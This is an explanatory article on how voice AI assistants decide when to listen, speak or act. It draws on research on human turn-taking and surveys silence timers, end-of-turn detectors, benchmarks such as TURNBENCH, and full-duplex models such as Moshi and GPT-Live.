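# How AI assistants decide when to listen, when to speak, and how to follow a user who changes their mind

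## What an interaction model decides, and how people manage conversation

An interaction model is the part of an AI system that decides, from moment to moment, whether to listen, speak or act. People make the same decisions when they talk to each other, usually without noticing. Most of the terms for describing what an assistant does come from research on human conversation.

Suppose someone is planning a trip aloud with a voice assistant. "I want to fly to Lisbon on Tuesday, no, Wednesday," the user says, "and then, um." A second and a half of silence follows. "I should change some money first, because Portugal doesn't use the euro." (It does.)

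In those few seconds, the assistant must decide whether it may speak, whether it should, and what the user now wants. It could start speaking in the silence after "um", but the user clearly has more to say. The mistake about the euro should be corrected, but the user hasn't asked for a correction, so the assistant must weigh interrupting against waiting. The user also now wants to fly on Wednesday, which matters a lot if the assistant is already searching for Tuesday flights.

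A system can get any one of these decisions right and the others wrong. A user who says "let me write that down" has finished talking and needs no reply, while a warning may be worth interrupting someone to give. But the decisions inform each other. If a user pauses after saying "and then", part of the request is still to come, so a system that follows the content is more likely to keep waiting.

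The term "interaction model" is recent in this use, and its original sense is narrower. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* (2026), the AI company's announcement of a research preview on 11 May, reserves the term for models that handle interaction "natively rather than through external scaffolding". Scaffolding means separate components added to a model, such as voice activity detection, software that labels each moment of audio as speech or not speech. The company says its own model tracks whether a speaker is thinking, yielding, self-correcting or inviting a response, with no separate component for managing the dialogue. That definition assumes one kind of design is right, so it is awkward for comparing designs. In the wider sense, an interaction model is whatever makes the three decisions, whether that is an entire neural network or a timer attached to a speech recogniser.

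These systems differ mainly in how they handle the turn, a stretch of talk during which one party has the right to speak. A turn-based system takes in the user's whole turn before it starts to reply, while a full-duplex model keeps taking in audio as it speaks.

### Whose turn it is

The floor is the right to speak at a given moment. Silence within one speaker's turn is a pause, and silence between two speakers' turns is a gap. Nobody can tell which one a silence is until someone speaks. If a user says "um", falls silent and then goes on, the silence was a pause, but it would have been a gap if the assistant had spoken first.

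Some overlap, when both parties talk at once, is harmless. For example, listeners often produce a backchannel, a short acknowledgement such as "mm-hmm" that does not claim the floor, while the other person carries on. An interruption is overlap in which the newcomer wants the floor. *Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for speech models, divides interruptions by outcome. In a "floor-taking" interruption, the newcomer outlasts the first speaker, while in a "butting-in" interruption, the first speaker keeps going and the newcomer has to wait.

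The standard account of how people share the floor dates from 1974, when Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, derived a small set of rules from tape recordings of ordinary talk. Speakers build turns out of units: a word, a phrase, a clause, a sentence. A listener can usually tell what kind of unit is under way and roughly what it will take to finish it. The point where the unit could be complete is a "transition-relevance place", and there the rules apply in order:

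1. If the speaker has already picked who goes next, for instance by putting a question to someone, that person has the right and the duty to talk.
2. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, and the rules apply afresh at the next such place.

The user's sentence could have been complete after "Wednesday", and an assistant that started speaking there would not have broken any rule. "And then, um" starts a new unit with no clear ending yet, so it is still the user's turn during the silence.

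The rules also explain a lot of overlap without treating it as misbehaviour. Because the second rule gives the turn to whoever starts first, two people will sometimes start together. Speakers also stretch their last syllable, or add a "please" or a name after the sentence could have ended, and a prompt reply overlaps with the extra sound. These overlaps should be frequent and short, since they occur where the current speaker was about to stop.

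Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, checked this against about 38 hours of English telephone calls from the Switchboard collection. Only one person was talking 77% of the time, both were silent 19.2% of the time, and both talked at once 3.8% of the time. Yet 30% of speaker changes involved some overlap, with a median length of 205 milliseconds (ms). They then annotated 200 randomly chosen overlaps and found a backchannel or brief token of agreement in 73% of them. Software that treated every overlap as an attempt to take over the turn would therefore be wrong most of the time, at least on calls like these.

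### Checking that the other person has understood

People can take turns in an orderly way without understanding each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives a recorded exchange in which Alan says to Barbara, "do you and your husband have a car". Barbara answers "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara then says "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not managed to ask the question until Barbara showed that she had understood it. Grounding is the work two parties do to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes.

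On this account, each contribution has a presentation phase and an acceptance phase. The speaker presents an utterance, expecting evidence of a certain strength from the listener to be enough to show understanding. The listener accepts the utterance by giving that evidence. Until then, the listener may have missed the utterance, noticed that someone spoke without catching the words, or caught the words without understanding what the speaker meant. By asking "have a car?", Barbara shows Alan which part of his question needs attention, which a bare "sorry?" would not do.

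Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming it when nobody complains. A backchannel gives some evidence, because the listener has passed up a chance to ask for clarification. A fitting next turn gives more, because a sensible answer shows that the listener understood the question. The most basic evidence is continued attention, which people show largely by where they look. A voice-only assistant can't show attention this way, so its silence could equally mean that it is listening carefully or that the connection has dropped.

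People also try to minimize the total work that both of them do, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Clark and Brennan call this least collaborative effort, and it explains why the user said "Tuesday, no, Wednesday". Planning a flawless sentence takes time. It is often less work to start talking and fix the result, and less work for the speaker to fix it than for the listener, whose correction would take extra turns. But the listener then has to work out which words the speaker still stands by. Self-repair, a speaker's correction of their own words, also gives an assistant some reason to hold back from correcting the user. The user corrected "Tuesday" within a second, but won't correct the remark about the euro because they believe it.

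Thinking Machines cites the same chapter in its case against turn-based interfaces. According to its summary, communication improves when people can interact with the same things, receive what the other person produces as they produce it, and send and receive at the same time. A system that takes in nothing until the user has finished cannot signal understanding or confusion before then.

### Why listeners have to predict

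The gaps between turns are very short. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) timed responses in ten languages, from those of traditional indigenous communities to major world languages, and found that speakers of all ten avoid overlap and minimize silence between turns. Each language's average gap was within 250 ms of the overall mean. Levinson and Torreira list the averages, including 7 ms for Japanese, 236 ms for English and 468 ms for Danish. These figures are probably a little low for talk in general, because they come from responses to yes-no questions, which are easy to answer, and because the timing counted nods and audible intakes of breath as the start of a response.

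Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* repeated the measurement on Switchboard with about 2,000 times as many data points, covering every change of speaker, and found a broadly similar distribution. In sign languages, the most common interval between turns is also about 200 ms, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. But the range across languages may be wider than in the ten-language sample. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of the Australian language Garrwa, cites an average of 750 ms between question and answer, well above any in that sample. That average comes from only 62 exchanges and was measured with different methods.

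Producing speech takes much longer than 200 ms, according to laboratory estimates collected by Levinson and Torreira. After seeing a picture, people take about 600 ms to start naming it with one word: 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 ms to retrieve the word, and 350 ms to assemble its sounds. They take about 900 ms for three words and about 1,500 ms for a simple sentence describing a scene.

A listener who began planning only when the other person stopped talking would thus need well over half a second for a single word and a second and a half for a sentence. To come in after 200 ms, the listener must start planning a one-word reply about 400 ms before the speaker stops, and a sentence about 1,300 ms before. The average unbroken stretch of speech in the Switchboard calls lasts only 1,680 ms. Describing pictures differs from answering a friend, and context may speed up some of the steps,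 but it would have to speed them up enormously to close this gap. So listeners must work out where an utterance is heading, and start planning their reply, while the other person is still speaking.

Levinson and Torreira describe an experiment that shows this happening. Bögels and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they answered quiz questions. Some questions made the answer clear early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and others only at the end ("Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?"). Activity associated with producing speech appeared within 500 ms of when the answer became available, even with much of the question still to come.

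Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, doubt that people precisely predict when an utterance will end, which is a separate task from predicting its content. In Dutch, Swedish and Scottish English recordings, fewer than 1% of speaker changes came within 10 ms of the moment the previous speaker stopped, and about 40% involved overlap. In 41 to 45% of changes, the gap exceeded 200 ms, roughly the minimum time a person needs to respond vocally to a signal, so the next speaker could have been reacting to the end of the speech.

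Levinson and Torreira reply that listeners need about 200 ms to recognise a silence, because consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences nearly that long. Reacting and choosing between even two prepared answers brings the total to about 550 ms, and most speaker changes have already happened by then. A later experiment, *Vocal reaction times to speech offsets*, supports them on the shortest gaps. When sounds ended without the melody that normally closes an utterance, people took 283 ms on average to respond, and only 3% of responses took under 200 ms.

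The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The 200 ms reaction time comes from people uttering a single prearranged vowel, so reaction can explain when a reply starts but not how the speaker had it ready. Heldner and Edlund accept that people anticipate content and prepare their responses. Levinson and Torreira propose that a listener prepares a reply early, then waits for cues near the end of the turn before saying it. There is strong evidence that people prepare early, but much weaker evidence that they predict the end of a turn to a split second.

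Responding late also causes problems, because people read meaning into delay. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 ms or more tend to precede unwelcome responses, such as refusals. In one recorded call, a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answers his own question with "Probably not."

An assistant cannot avoid that problem just by replying as soon as the user goes quiet, because pauses within one person's speech are often longer than gaps between speakers. Heldner and Edlund found median pauses of 640 ms and median gaps of 520 ms in Swedish, and 580 ms and 470 ms in Scottish English. Pauses were also more numerous than gaps. In earlier Dutch figures from their survey, pauses between one speaker's successive utterances averaged 520 ms, gaps averaged 380 ms, and pauses inside an utterance averaged 300 ms. The rules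 of Sacks and colleagues predict that pauses between utterances will be longer than gaps, because the other person gets the first chance to speak at a possible ending, and the original speaker resumes only after that person doesn't take it.

The length of a silence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has finished, which is a problem for assistants that rely on a silence threshold. *Why ChatGPT Keeps Interrupting You* (Shapland, 2025), a talk by an engineer at the voice-software company LiveKit, describes a patient who called a dental practice and was interrupted by the voice assistant while starting to explain the problem. The patient hung up, and the dentist stopped paying the developer.

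Human listeners use both words and melody to judge when a speaker will finish. In a Dutch experiment that Levinson and Torreira review, people heard questions such as "So you're a student?" and "So you're a student at Radboud University?" and pressed a button when they expected the end. When the experimenters spliced the final-sounding "student" into the longer question, listeners often pressed too soon. When they cut the longer question off after "student", leaving a grammatical sentence without its closing melody, listeners took about 400 ms to respond after the sound stopped, compared with about 100 ms when the melody was there.

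## Detecting when the user has finished speaking

A turn-based system has to decide that the user has finished before it can reply. This decision is called end-of-turn detection, and most voice assistants have made it by timing silences. The usual pipeline has five steps:

1. Voice activity detection picks out the speech in the incoming audio.
2. A timer starts when the speech stops. If the user speaks again, the timer resets. If the silence reaches a set length, the system treats the turn as over.
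3. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text, usually while the first two steps are still running.
4. A language model writes a reply.
5. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

The simplest voice activity detectors compare the loudness of the audio with a threshold, while others use a small neural network to classify it. OpenAI lets developers adjust the threshold and the silence timer in its Realtime API, an interface for building voice assistants. Its developer guide, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, says that a higher threshold requires louder audio, which might help in noisy places. The timer is 500 ms by default. The reference page *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection* warns that with a shorter timer the model "may jump in on short pauses from the user".

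Later stages normally have to wait for the timer. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's earlier voice systems, the language model could start work only after a small turn detector had made its decision.

Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, measured the other delays. They played recordings of a truck operator haggling over freight rates to several voice agents and timed each reply from the listener's side. In an agent built with Pipecat, an open-source framework, the final transcript arrived a median of 231 ms after the caller stopped. This was nearly always before the end-of-turn decision, so transcription rarely added to the wait. The language model took 687 ms to produce the first piece of its reply. The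 caller's total wait was a median of 1.8 seconds for replies that didn't need an outside tool, such as a price check.

An agent can hide some of this delay by preparing its reply early, as human listeners do. LiveKit's framework lets the language model begin a reply before the system has confirmed the end of the turn, but the agent still waits for that confirmation before speaking.

### What a silence timer costs

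Suppose the lengths of a user's pauses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 400 ms. The share of pauses longer than *t* milliseconds is then e^(−*t*/400). An assistant that starts speaking after 500 ms of silence would interrupt about 29% of pauses, and one that waits 1,000 ms would interrupt about 8%, but the longer wait adds half a second to every reply.

The risk of interrupting the user rises with each pause in a turn. If the user pauses three times, and the lengths of the pauses are independent, a 500 ms timer will interrupt at least once in 64% of turns and a 1,000 ms timer in 23%. Reducing interruptions to 1% of pauses would require a timer of more than 1.8 seconds, and the user would have to wait that long after every turn, even a short answer like "yes".

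A fixed timer also works poorly on real pauses. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 633 pauses in Turkish video calls, with a median length of 0.5 seconds. A fixed timer would have to wait 1.38 seconds to interrupt no more than 10% of them.

### Weighing an interruption against a silence

A timer waits equally long after "yes" and after "I want to go to", even though the system should wait much longer after the second. *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems* (Raux and Eskenazi, 2009) instead describes a system that chooses when to speak based on how likely it is that the user has finished, and on how bad it would be to speak too early or wait too long.

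Their model has six states. In one, the user has the floor, and in another, the system does. Two more cover both claiming the floor, and the last two cover neither claiming it, depending on who had it before. The states describe what people intend or are obliged to do, so the user still has the floor during a pause. Since the system can't observe the user's intentions, it keeps a probability for each state and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

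Raux and Eskenazi based the penalty for each action on Sacks and colleagues' observation that people try to minimize gaps and overlaps. An action that ends a gap or overlap has no penalty. Creating an unwanted one has a fixed penalty, and the penalty for letting one continue can grow with time.

For end-of-turn detection, only two states matter: the user still has the floor, or has released it. Let *p* be the probability that the user has released it, *C* the cost of cutting in, and *t* the length of the silence so far. If waiting costs one unit per millisecond of silence, then:

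- The expected cost of speaking now is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
- The expected cost of waiting is *p* × *t*.

The system speaks once the expected harm of waiting exceeds that of speaking. As the silence continues, the harm from waiting grows, and so does *p*, the probability that the user has finished, because most pauses would have ended by then. If *q* is that probability at the start of the silence and pause lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, Bayes' rule gives *p* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × e^(−*t*/*m*)) after a silence of length *t*.

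This example uses the same 400 ms mean as before and a cut-in cost of 5,000, the value Raux and Eskenazi used in their live test. If the user's words make it 90% likely when the silence begins that the turn is over, the system speaks after about 280 ms. At 50% it waits about 760 ms, and at 20% about 1,140 ms. Half of all pauses last longer than 280 ms, but at 90% only one silence in ten is a pause, so the system interrupts in about 5% of these silences. That is roughly the same rate as at 20%, where it waits much longer.

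Sometimes the system doesn't need to wait until it detects a silence. When someone answers "yes" to a yes-no question, they have almost certainly finished. For these cases, Raux and Eskenazi used a second estimate of the probability that the user has finished, which the system updated whenever the recogniser produced a new partial transcript. With the fixed waiting cost of 500 from their live test, the system speaks immediately if this probability exceeds 91%.

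A trial on a telephone service that gave bus times to the public compared the model with a fixed timer of 555 ms. Over ten days, 171 calls used the model and 148 used the timer. With the model, the system replied 193 ms sooner on average. It also interrupted callers slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

If used only to label each silence as a pause or an ending, the probability estimates behind this improvement would have done little or no better than always guessing the more common answer. They were still useful for choosing how long to wait, because a system can respond quickly in clear cases and wait longer in doubtful ones. The most informative input was a score for whether the words so far looked like a complete utterance.

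The model's penalties were rough. Cutting off a greeting carried the same penalty as cutting off an address, and Raux and Eskenazi suggested that user studies would be a better way to set these values.

### Predicting the end from words and sound

In *Turn-Yielding Cues in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Gravano and Hirschberg (2009) found that the chance of a listener trying to take a turn rose linearly with the number of cues in the speaker's words and voice. Erik Ekstedt and Gabriel Skantze at KTH in Stockholm later built two neural network models that learn such cues from recorded conversations, without anyone having to list them.

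The first uses only words. Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) built *TurnGPT* by further training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on dialogues in which a special symbol marked the start of each speaker's turn. A language model gives a probability to everything that could come next in a text, so after every word TurnGPT also gave the probability that the speaker was about to change.

In an example exchange, one person says "yesterday we met in the park", the other asks "okay when will you meet again", and the first answers "tomorrow". "Yesterday" and "tomorrow" are the same kind of word, but only "tomorrow" is a complete turn, because it answers a question. "When will you meet" is grammatically complete, but since the two people have already met, "again" is likely to follow. Unlike TurnGPT, an older type of network trained for comparison gave fairly high probabilities of a speaker change after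 both "yesterday" and "when will you meet".

On spoken conversations, TurnGPT's balanced accuracy was 82%, against 75% for the older network. This measure averages the share of turn endings that a model recognises and the share of other words that it correctly treats as mid-turn. Accuracy fell most when the model was given only the current turn. But a text-only model can't use the closing intonation that listeners relied on in the Dutch "So you're a student?" experiment.

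The second model, described in *Voice Activity Projection* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2022), works from sound. Its network receives the combined audio of both speakers, along with who is speaking at that moment and how the talking has been divided between them so far. A hundred times a second, it predicts who will be speaking during the next two seconds.

The forecast divides those two seconds into four bins, lasting 200, 400, 600 and 800 ms. The later bins are longer because the more distant future is harder to predict. In each bin, each of the two speakers is either active or not, which makes eight yes-or-no values and 2^8 = 256 possible patterns. The network assigns a probability to each pattern. Training the network requires only a record of who spoke when.

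Ekstedt and Skantze predicted whole patterns because separate predictions for each bin can't distinguish some very different outcomes. If a network gave every bin a probability of 50%, that could mean that one person will talk throughout, with either person equally likely, or that the two will trade places every few hundred milliseconds. Only the first is plausible, and a forecast over whole patterns can assign it a higher probability.

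To predict who will speak after a silence, the system adds up the probabilities of the patterns in which only the user is speaking during the last two bins, does the same for the other party, and compares the totals. To anticipate the end of a turn while the user is still talking, the system can include patterns in which the user carries on briefly and the other party then takes over. A pattern in which the listener speaks briefly and the current speaker is still talking at the end of the window indicates a backchannel.

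On telephone calls, the model achieved an F1 score of 0.899 for distinguishing pauses from changes of speaker, compared with 0.843 for always guessing that the same person would continue. F1 combines how many events a model finds with how often it is right, and has a maximum of 1. For changes of speaker alone, the model's F1 was only 0.510. In a follow-up paper, *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) altered the speech signal and showed that these models had learned to use prosody (the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech) without being given measurements of it.

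### Detectors in current products

Products generally combine a detector like these with a silence timer. OpenAI's Realtime API still uses only a silence timer by default, which OpenAI calls "server VAD". An optional "semantic VAD" estimates the probability that the user has finished and sets the wait accordingly. If the user trails off with "uhhm", for example, the probability will be low and the system will wait longer, according to OpenAI's reference page. Developers can also choose an "eagerness" level, which changes the maximum wait. Semantic VAD resembles Raux and Eskenazi's scheme, and the eagerness setting has a similar role to the costs in that scheme.

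Other detectors differ in their inputs. The LiveKit detector that Shapland described in 2025 reads the text of the last four turns and extends the timer if the current turn looks unfinished. Smart Turn, an open model that Pipecat uses, works from audio. Some speech recognisers now produce an end-of-turn signal along with the transcript, but Shapland points out that they receive only the user's speech. Without the assistant's question, a recogniser would have trouble identifying "tomorrow" as a complete answer.

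*The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a method for training a recogniser of this kind. Li and Shi's first eight attempts seemed to run into a trade-off, with some versions interrupting constantly and others hardly ever replying. The problem came from training labels that depended on what happened next. When a speaker finished a sentence and paused, the label was "end" if someone else spoke next and "pause" if the same person went on, even though the audio up to that point could be indistinguishable.

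The test clips had a related flaw, because they stopped at the last word, without the silence that follows in real life. One version recognised 10% of endings on those clips, and 100% after Li and Shi added a second of silence.

They replaced the labels with one rule: mark an ending if the words so far are complete and the silence has lasted at least 0.3 seconds. On recordings of English meetings, the resulting model caught 97% of turn endings with a median delay of 0.39 seconds and made 0.3 false detections per minute of speech. A one-second timer caught the same share but with a delay of 1.15 seconds and 1.4 false detections per minute.

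However, the scoring makes the model look better than it is. If someone ended an utterance, paused for 0.3 to 2 seconds and then continued, Li and Shi did not count detecting an ending there as an error, because nobody could have known that more was coming. Their model treated all of these pauses as endings, while the one-second timer did so for 81%. An assistant that replied each time would interrupt people who had only stopped to think of their next sentence.

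A mistaken detection doesn't always cause an audible interruption, though. In the freight calls, Pipecat's detector split the caller's lines 513 times over 77 calls, and LiveKit's did so 43 times. But Pipecat joined the pieces before answering, and its agent and the caller talked over each other only once. LiveKit's detector made the opposite mistake in 31.2% of responses, failing to detect that the caller had finished and waiting its maximum of 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6.

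### Comparing detectors on the same conversations

The figures above are hard to compare because each developer tests on different recordings and counts errors differently. In *TURNBENCH*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) gave 14 systems the same test. They recorded 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors, in six styles ranging from casual chat to argument and instruction. Three people labelled each stretch of speech, and the benchmark kept the labels that at least two of them agreed on.

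In the test, a system must report when it decides that a turn has ended. The decision counts as correct if it comes between 0.25 seconds before the true end and 3 seconds after it. It counts as a false alarm if the system reports an ending during a pause and the same speaker then continues. For systems with an adjustable threshold, Jiang and colleagues used a separate set of conversations to choose the setting that found the most endings while raising false alarms on at most 10% of pauses.

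| System | Turn endings found | Pauses mistaken for endings | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness threshold | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 ms |
| OpenAI server VAD | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI semantic VAD | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Smart Turn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| Voice activity projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |

Voice activity projection did best among the systems that kept false alarms low. OpenAI's plain timing detected more endings, and sooner, but it also misclassified more than half of all pauses as endings. The delay figure for Gemini 3.1 Live, a Google voice model, includes the time it took to produce a reply, because Jiang and colleagues could observe only when it began to speak.

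OpenAI's semantic mode may work better in real use than it did in this test. The test counts a decision more than three seconds late as a miss, and in a recording the other person has usually replied by then. With a real assistant, the user would wait in silence until the detector eventually let the assistant reply. The comparison may also favour the research models, since Jiang and colleagues retrained those with accessible training code on similar conversations but tested the commercial tools without retraining them.

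Even the best system is slow by human standards. When turns changed smoothly between the actors, the next speaker started a median of 151 ms before the previous turn ended. None of the systems with few false alarms came close to that.

The benchmark also tests whether a system can detect when a listener interrupts the speaker. Voice activity projection again did best among the more selective systems, catching 94.5% of interruptions, but with a median delay of 994 ms. It also reacted to 10.7% of the backchannels and noises it should have ignored. OpenAI's server VAD took only 184 ms but reacted to 45.8% of these backchannels and noises. An interruption at first sounds just like an "mm-hmm", so a system has to listen longer to tell them apart.

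### Where detectors fail

Pauses after a complete clause are the hardest to recognise. Bayrak and colleagues tested three text-based detectors on their Turkish calls, using only the moments when someone had just stopped talking. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, LiveKit's multilingual detector scored 0.537 and a Turkish version of TurnGPT scored 0.638. Adding TurnGPT's score to a timer cut the 1.38-second delay by only about 0.09 seconds at the same rate of interruptions.

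Turkish usually puts the verb last, so the ending of the final word provides much of the evidence that a sentence is complete. In *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026), an earlier study of the same model, cutting the final word to its first four letters reduced average precision, a measure of how well the model picked out turn endings, by 32 to 44%. Doing the same to a random word inside the sentence had little effect. So the model had learned what a complete Turkish sentence looks like, but a complete sentence doesn't always end a turn, because people often finish one, pause and begin another.

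Timing helps with these cases. Simple measures, such as how long the person had been talking and how long ago the other party last had a turn, were about as informative as the words, and combining timing with words worked better than using either alone. The study covers only six speakers and under two hours of talk, so its exact figures may not apply to other users.

Both timers and language models can mistake the pauses in a dictated number for the end of the user's turn. Li and Shi played their systems ten-digit phone numbers, spoken in groups of three, three and four digits with pauses between the groups. A 0.5-second timer cut in twice per number on average, and a one-second timer 0.74 times. Their own model, when trained only on conversation, produced nearly five false endings per number because it treated each group of digits as a complete thought.

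Training on dictated numbers brought that down to 0.16, although the model then recognised the real end of the number only 88% of the time. It had also learned to end numbers at the length of a phone number, so it announced the end of a 16-digit card number after ten digits. The model may also be slow to react to very short commands such as "Stop!", because Li and Shi had treated most utterances of one or two words as incomplete to keep it from responding to backchannels.

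The evidence is less direct for second-language speakers. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites research by de Jong, which found that they pause disproportionately within clauses rather than between them. *ConversAR* (2025), a study of an augmented-reality system for language learners, notes that voice-only systems struggle to tell whether someone has stopped or is pausing to think. A detector that uses the speaker's words might serve these speakers better than a timer, since an unfinished clause is good evidence that more is coming, but only if the speech recogniser transcribes those words correctly.

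People who stutter may go silent partway through a word, and a timer can't distinguish that from the end of a turn. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), a study of how people who stutter use speech recognition, participants described voice assistants cutting them off. One said the resulting pressure to rush made their speech worse, which would make another interruption more likely. Another, who often blocks on their own name, said being cut off made them want to use the assistant even less. Some phones avoid the problem by letting the user hold down a button until they have finished speaking.

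## Models that listen while they speak

The detectors described so far signal when a turn-based model may start replying. A full-duplex model listens continuously, even while it speaks, so it can wait, reply or stop talking at any moment without that signal.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*, treat the difference between the two kinds of model as one of scale. Both work through a conversation unit by unit. In unit *i*, the model receives some of the user's audio, *X*ᵢ, and produces an output, *Y*ᵢ, based on that audio and on the conversation so far, *H*ᵢ. The probability of all its outputs is the product of the probabilities for each unit:

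*p*(*Y* | *X*) = ∏ *p*(*Y*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ, *H*ᵢ)

A turn-based model processes the user's whole turn as one unit, however long it lasts. The unit in a full-duplex model is a fixed slice of time, often between 80 ms and a second, and the model can output silence for any slice. A full-duplex conversation can therefore be seen as an ordinary conversation with very short turns, many of them silent.

### Control tokens and parallel streams

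One way to build such a model is to give an existing language model a few extra tokens that stand for decisions instead of words. Tokens are the units of text a language model reads and writes. In 2024, Wang, Lu and colleagues placed a language model between a speech recogniser and a speech synthesiser (*A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Model*). The model is always either speaking or listening, and it has four control tokens: start speaking, keep speaking, start listening and keep listening.

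The recogniser sends its results in chunks of 640 ms. If the user talks over the assistant, the recognised words are inserted into the model's unfinished reply, and the model must continue the text with either "keep speaking" or "start listening". If the user is silent while the model is listening, the recogniser sends an empty chunk, so the text records that time has passed.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 dialogues that GPT-4 had written and marked up with these tokens. In simulated conversations, its average delay was less than a third that of turn-based systems, and over half of its replies began within 500 ms. The model responded properly to 96.7% of user interruptions, but only 54.7% of its own interruptions were appropriate. It also received only the user's words, not their intonation. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026)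 describes a recent system of this type, DuplexCascade, which uses control tokens to choose between waiting, responding and backchannelling.

The French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi in 2024. Every 80 ms, the model predicts the next piece of its own text, its own audio and the user's audio, as parallel streams on one timeline. It has no token for starting a speaking turn, and it stays quiet by predicting silence for its own audio stream.

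*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kyutai built its model from a text model with 7 billion parameters, which it trained on 7 million hours of transcribed audio. It then added recordings with separated speakers, including 2,000 hours of telephone calls, and more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue.

Moshi seems to have learned something about upcoming turns. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Moshi talk to each other and trained a small network on their internal states. Those states contained information that helped predict changes of speaker before they happened.

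But Moshi's output contains no explicit decision to speak, as Chen and colleagues point out, so developers can't inspect or constrain that decision. Moshi also handles pauses badly. When Chang and colleagues played it synthetic clips in which a user paused mid-turn, it started its own turn every time.

Moshi merges the user's stream with its own before they enter the language model. This method, called channel fusion, has risks of its own. In *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared it with keeping the user's audio in a separate memory that the model reads from as it talks. They built both versions from the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model and trained them the same way.

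The fused version scored 57.3 on a set of spoken general-knowledge questions, compared with 40.3 for the version with separate memory. It also responded to 72% of user interruptions, compared with 32%. But when it missed an interruption, it often mixed the user's words into its own answer and became incoherent, while the other version usually continued its original answer. Lu and colleagues based this last comparison on reading failed cases, and they tested only one model size.

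### One second in 200 ms slices

TML-Interaction-Small, the model Thinking Machines announced in May 2026, puts both sides of the conversation into a single sequence. It divides time into 200 ms slices. According to *Native Interaction Models* (2026), it processes them in the order input 0, output 0, input 1, output 1, and so on. Each input slice can include video as well as sound. Thinking Machines trained the model from scratch, without attaching a large ready-made speech recogniser or synthesiser.

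Here is how one second of the trip-planning conversation might go, as the user says "and then, um", pauses, and continues:

| Input slice | User's audio | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 ms | "and then" | silence |
| 200–400 ms | "um" | silence |
| 400–600 ms | silence | silence |
| 600–800 ms | silence | "mm-" |
| 800–1,000 ms | "I should" | "-hmm" |

The model must receive each input slice before producing the matching output, so the user hears that output during the next slice or later. The "mm-hmm" therefore overlaps harmlessly with "I should".

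A silence timer would have started counting in the third row. The model instead produces 200 ms of silence the same way it produces speech, by continuing the sequence so far. If the user had said "on Wednesday, please" instead of "and then, um", the same silence in the third and fourth inputs would have followed a complete request, and the model could have started its answer in the third row.

Silence and overlap stay in the sequence, so the model has a record of how long each lasted. Thinking Machines says the model has "a direct sense of elapsed time", which a turn-based model lacks if it receives only the user's finished turns.

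Slice length limits how fast the model can react. If a user says "stop" at the start of a slice, the model receives the word 200 ms later and then needs time to compute its output. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) argues that an assistant must stop within roughly 200 ms of an interruption to feel substantively full-duplex. It classes some systems that work in chunks as only apparently full-duplex, because they keep generating speech across the chunk boundary after the user has cut in. A design with 200 ms slices can sometimes just meet that target, and one with 640 ms chunks will usually miss it.

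Interleaving the two sides also uses more memory. Lu and colleagues note that it makes the sequence roughly twice as long as fusing the streams does, and that many of the added entries record only the user's silence.

### GPT-Live without a turn detector

OpenAI put a full-duplex model into ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It receives audio continuously, so unlike OpenAI's earlier voice systems, it doesn't have to wait for a separate turn detector.

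*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-Live-1's size, training data or architectural details, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses parallel streams, interleaved slices or something else. In matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to OpenAI's previous voice mode 75.7% of the time, and preferred the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2% of the time. OpenAI compared the models only with its previous voice mode, so these results don't show how they rank against rivals.

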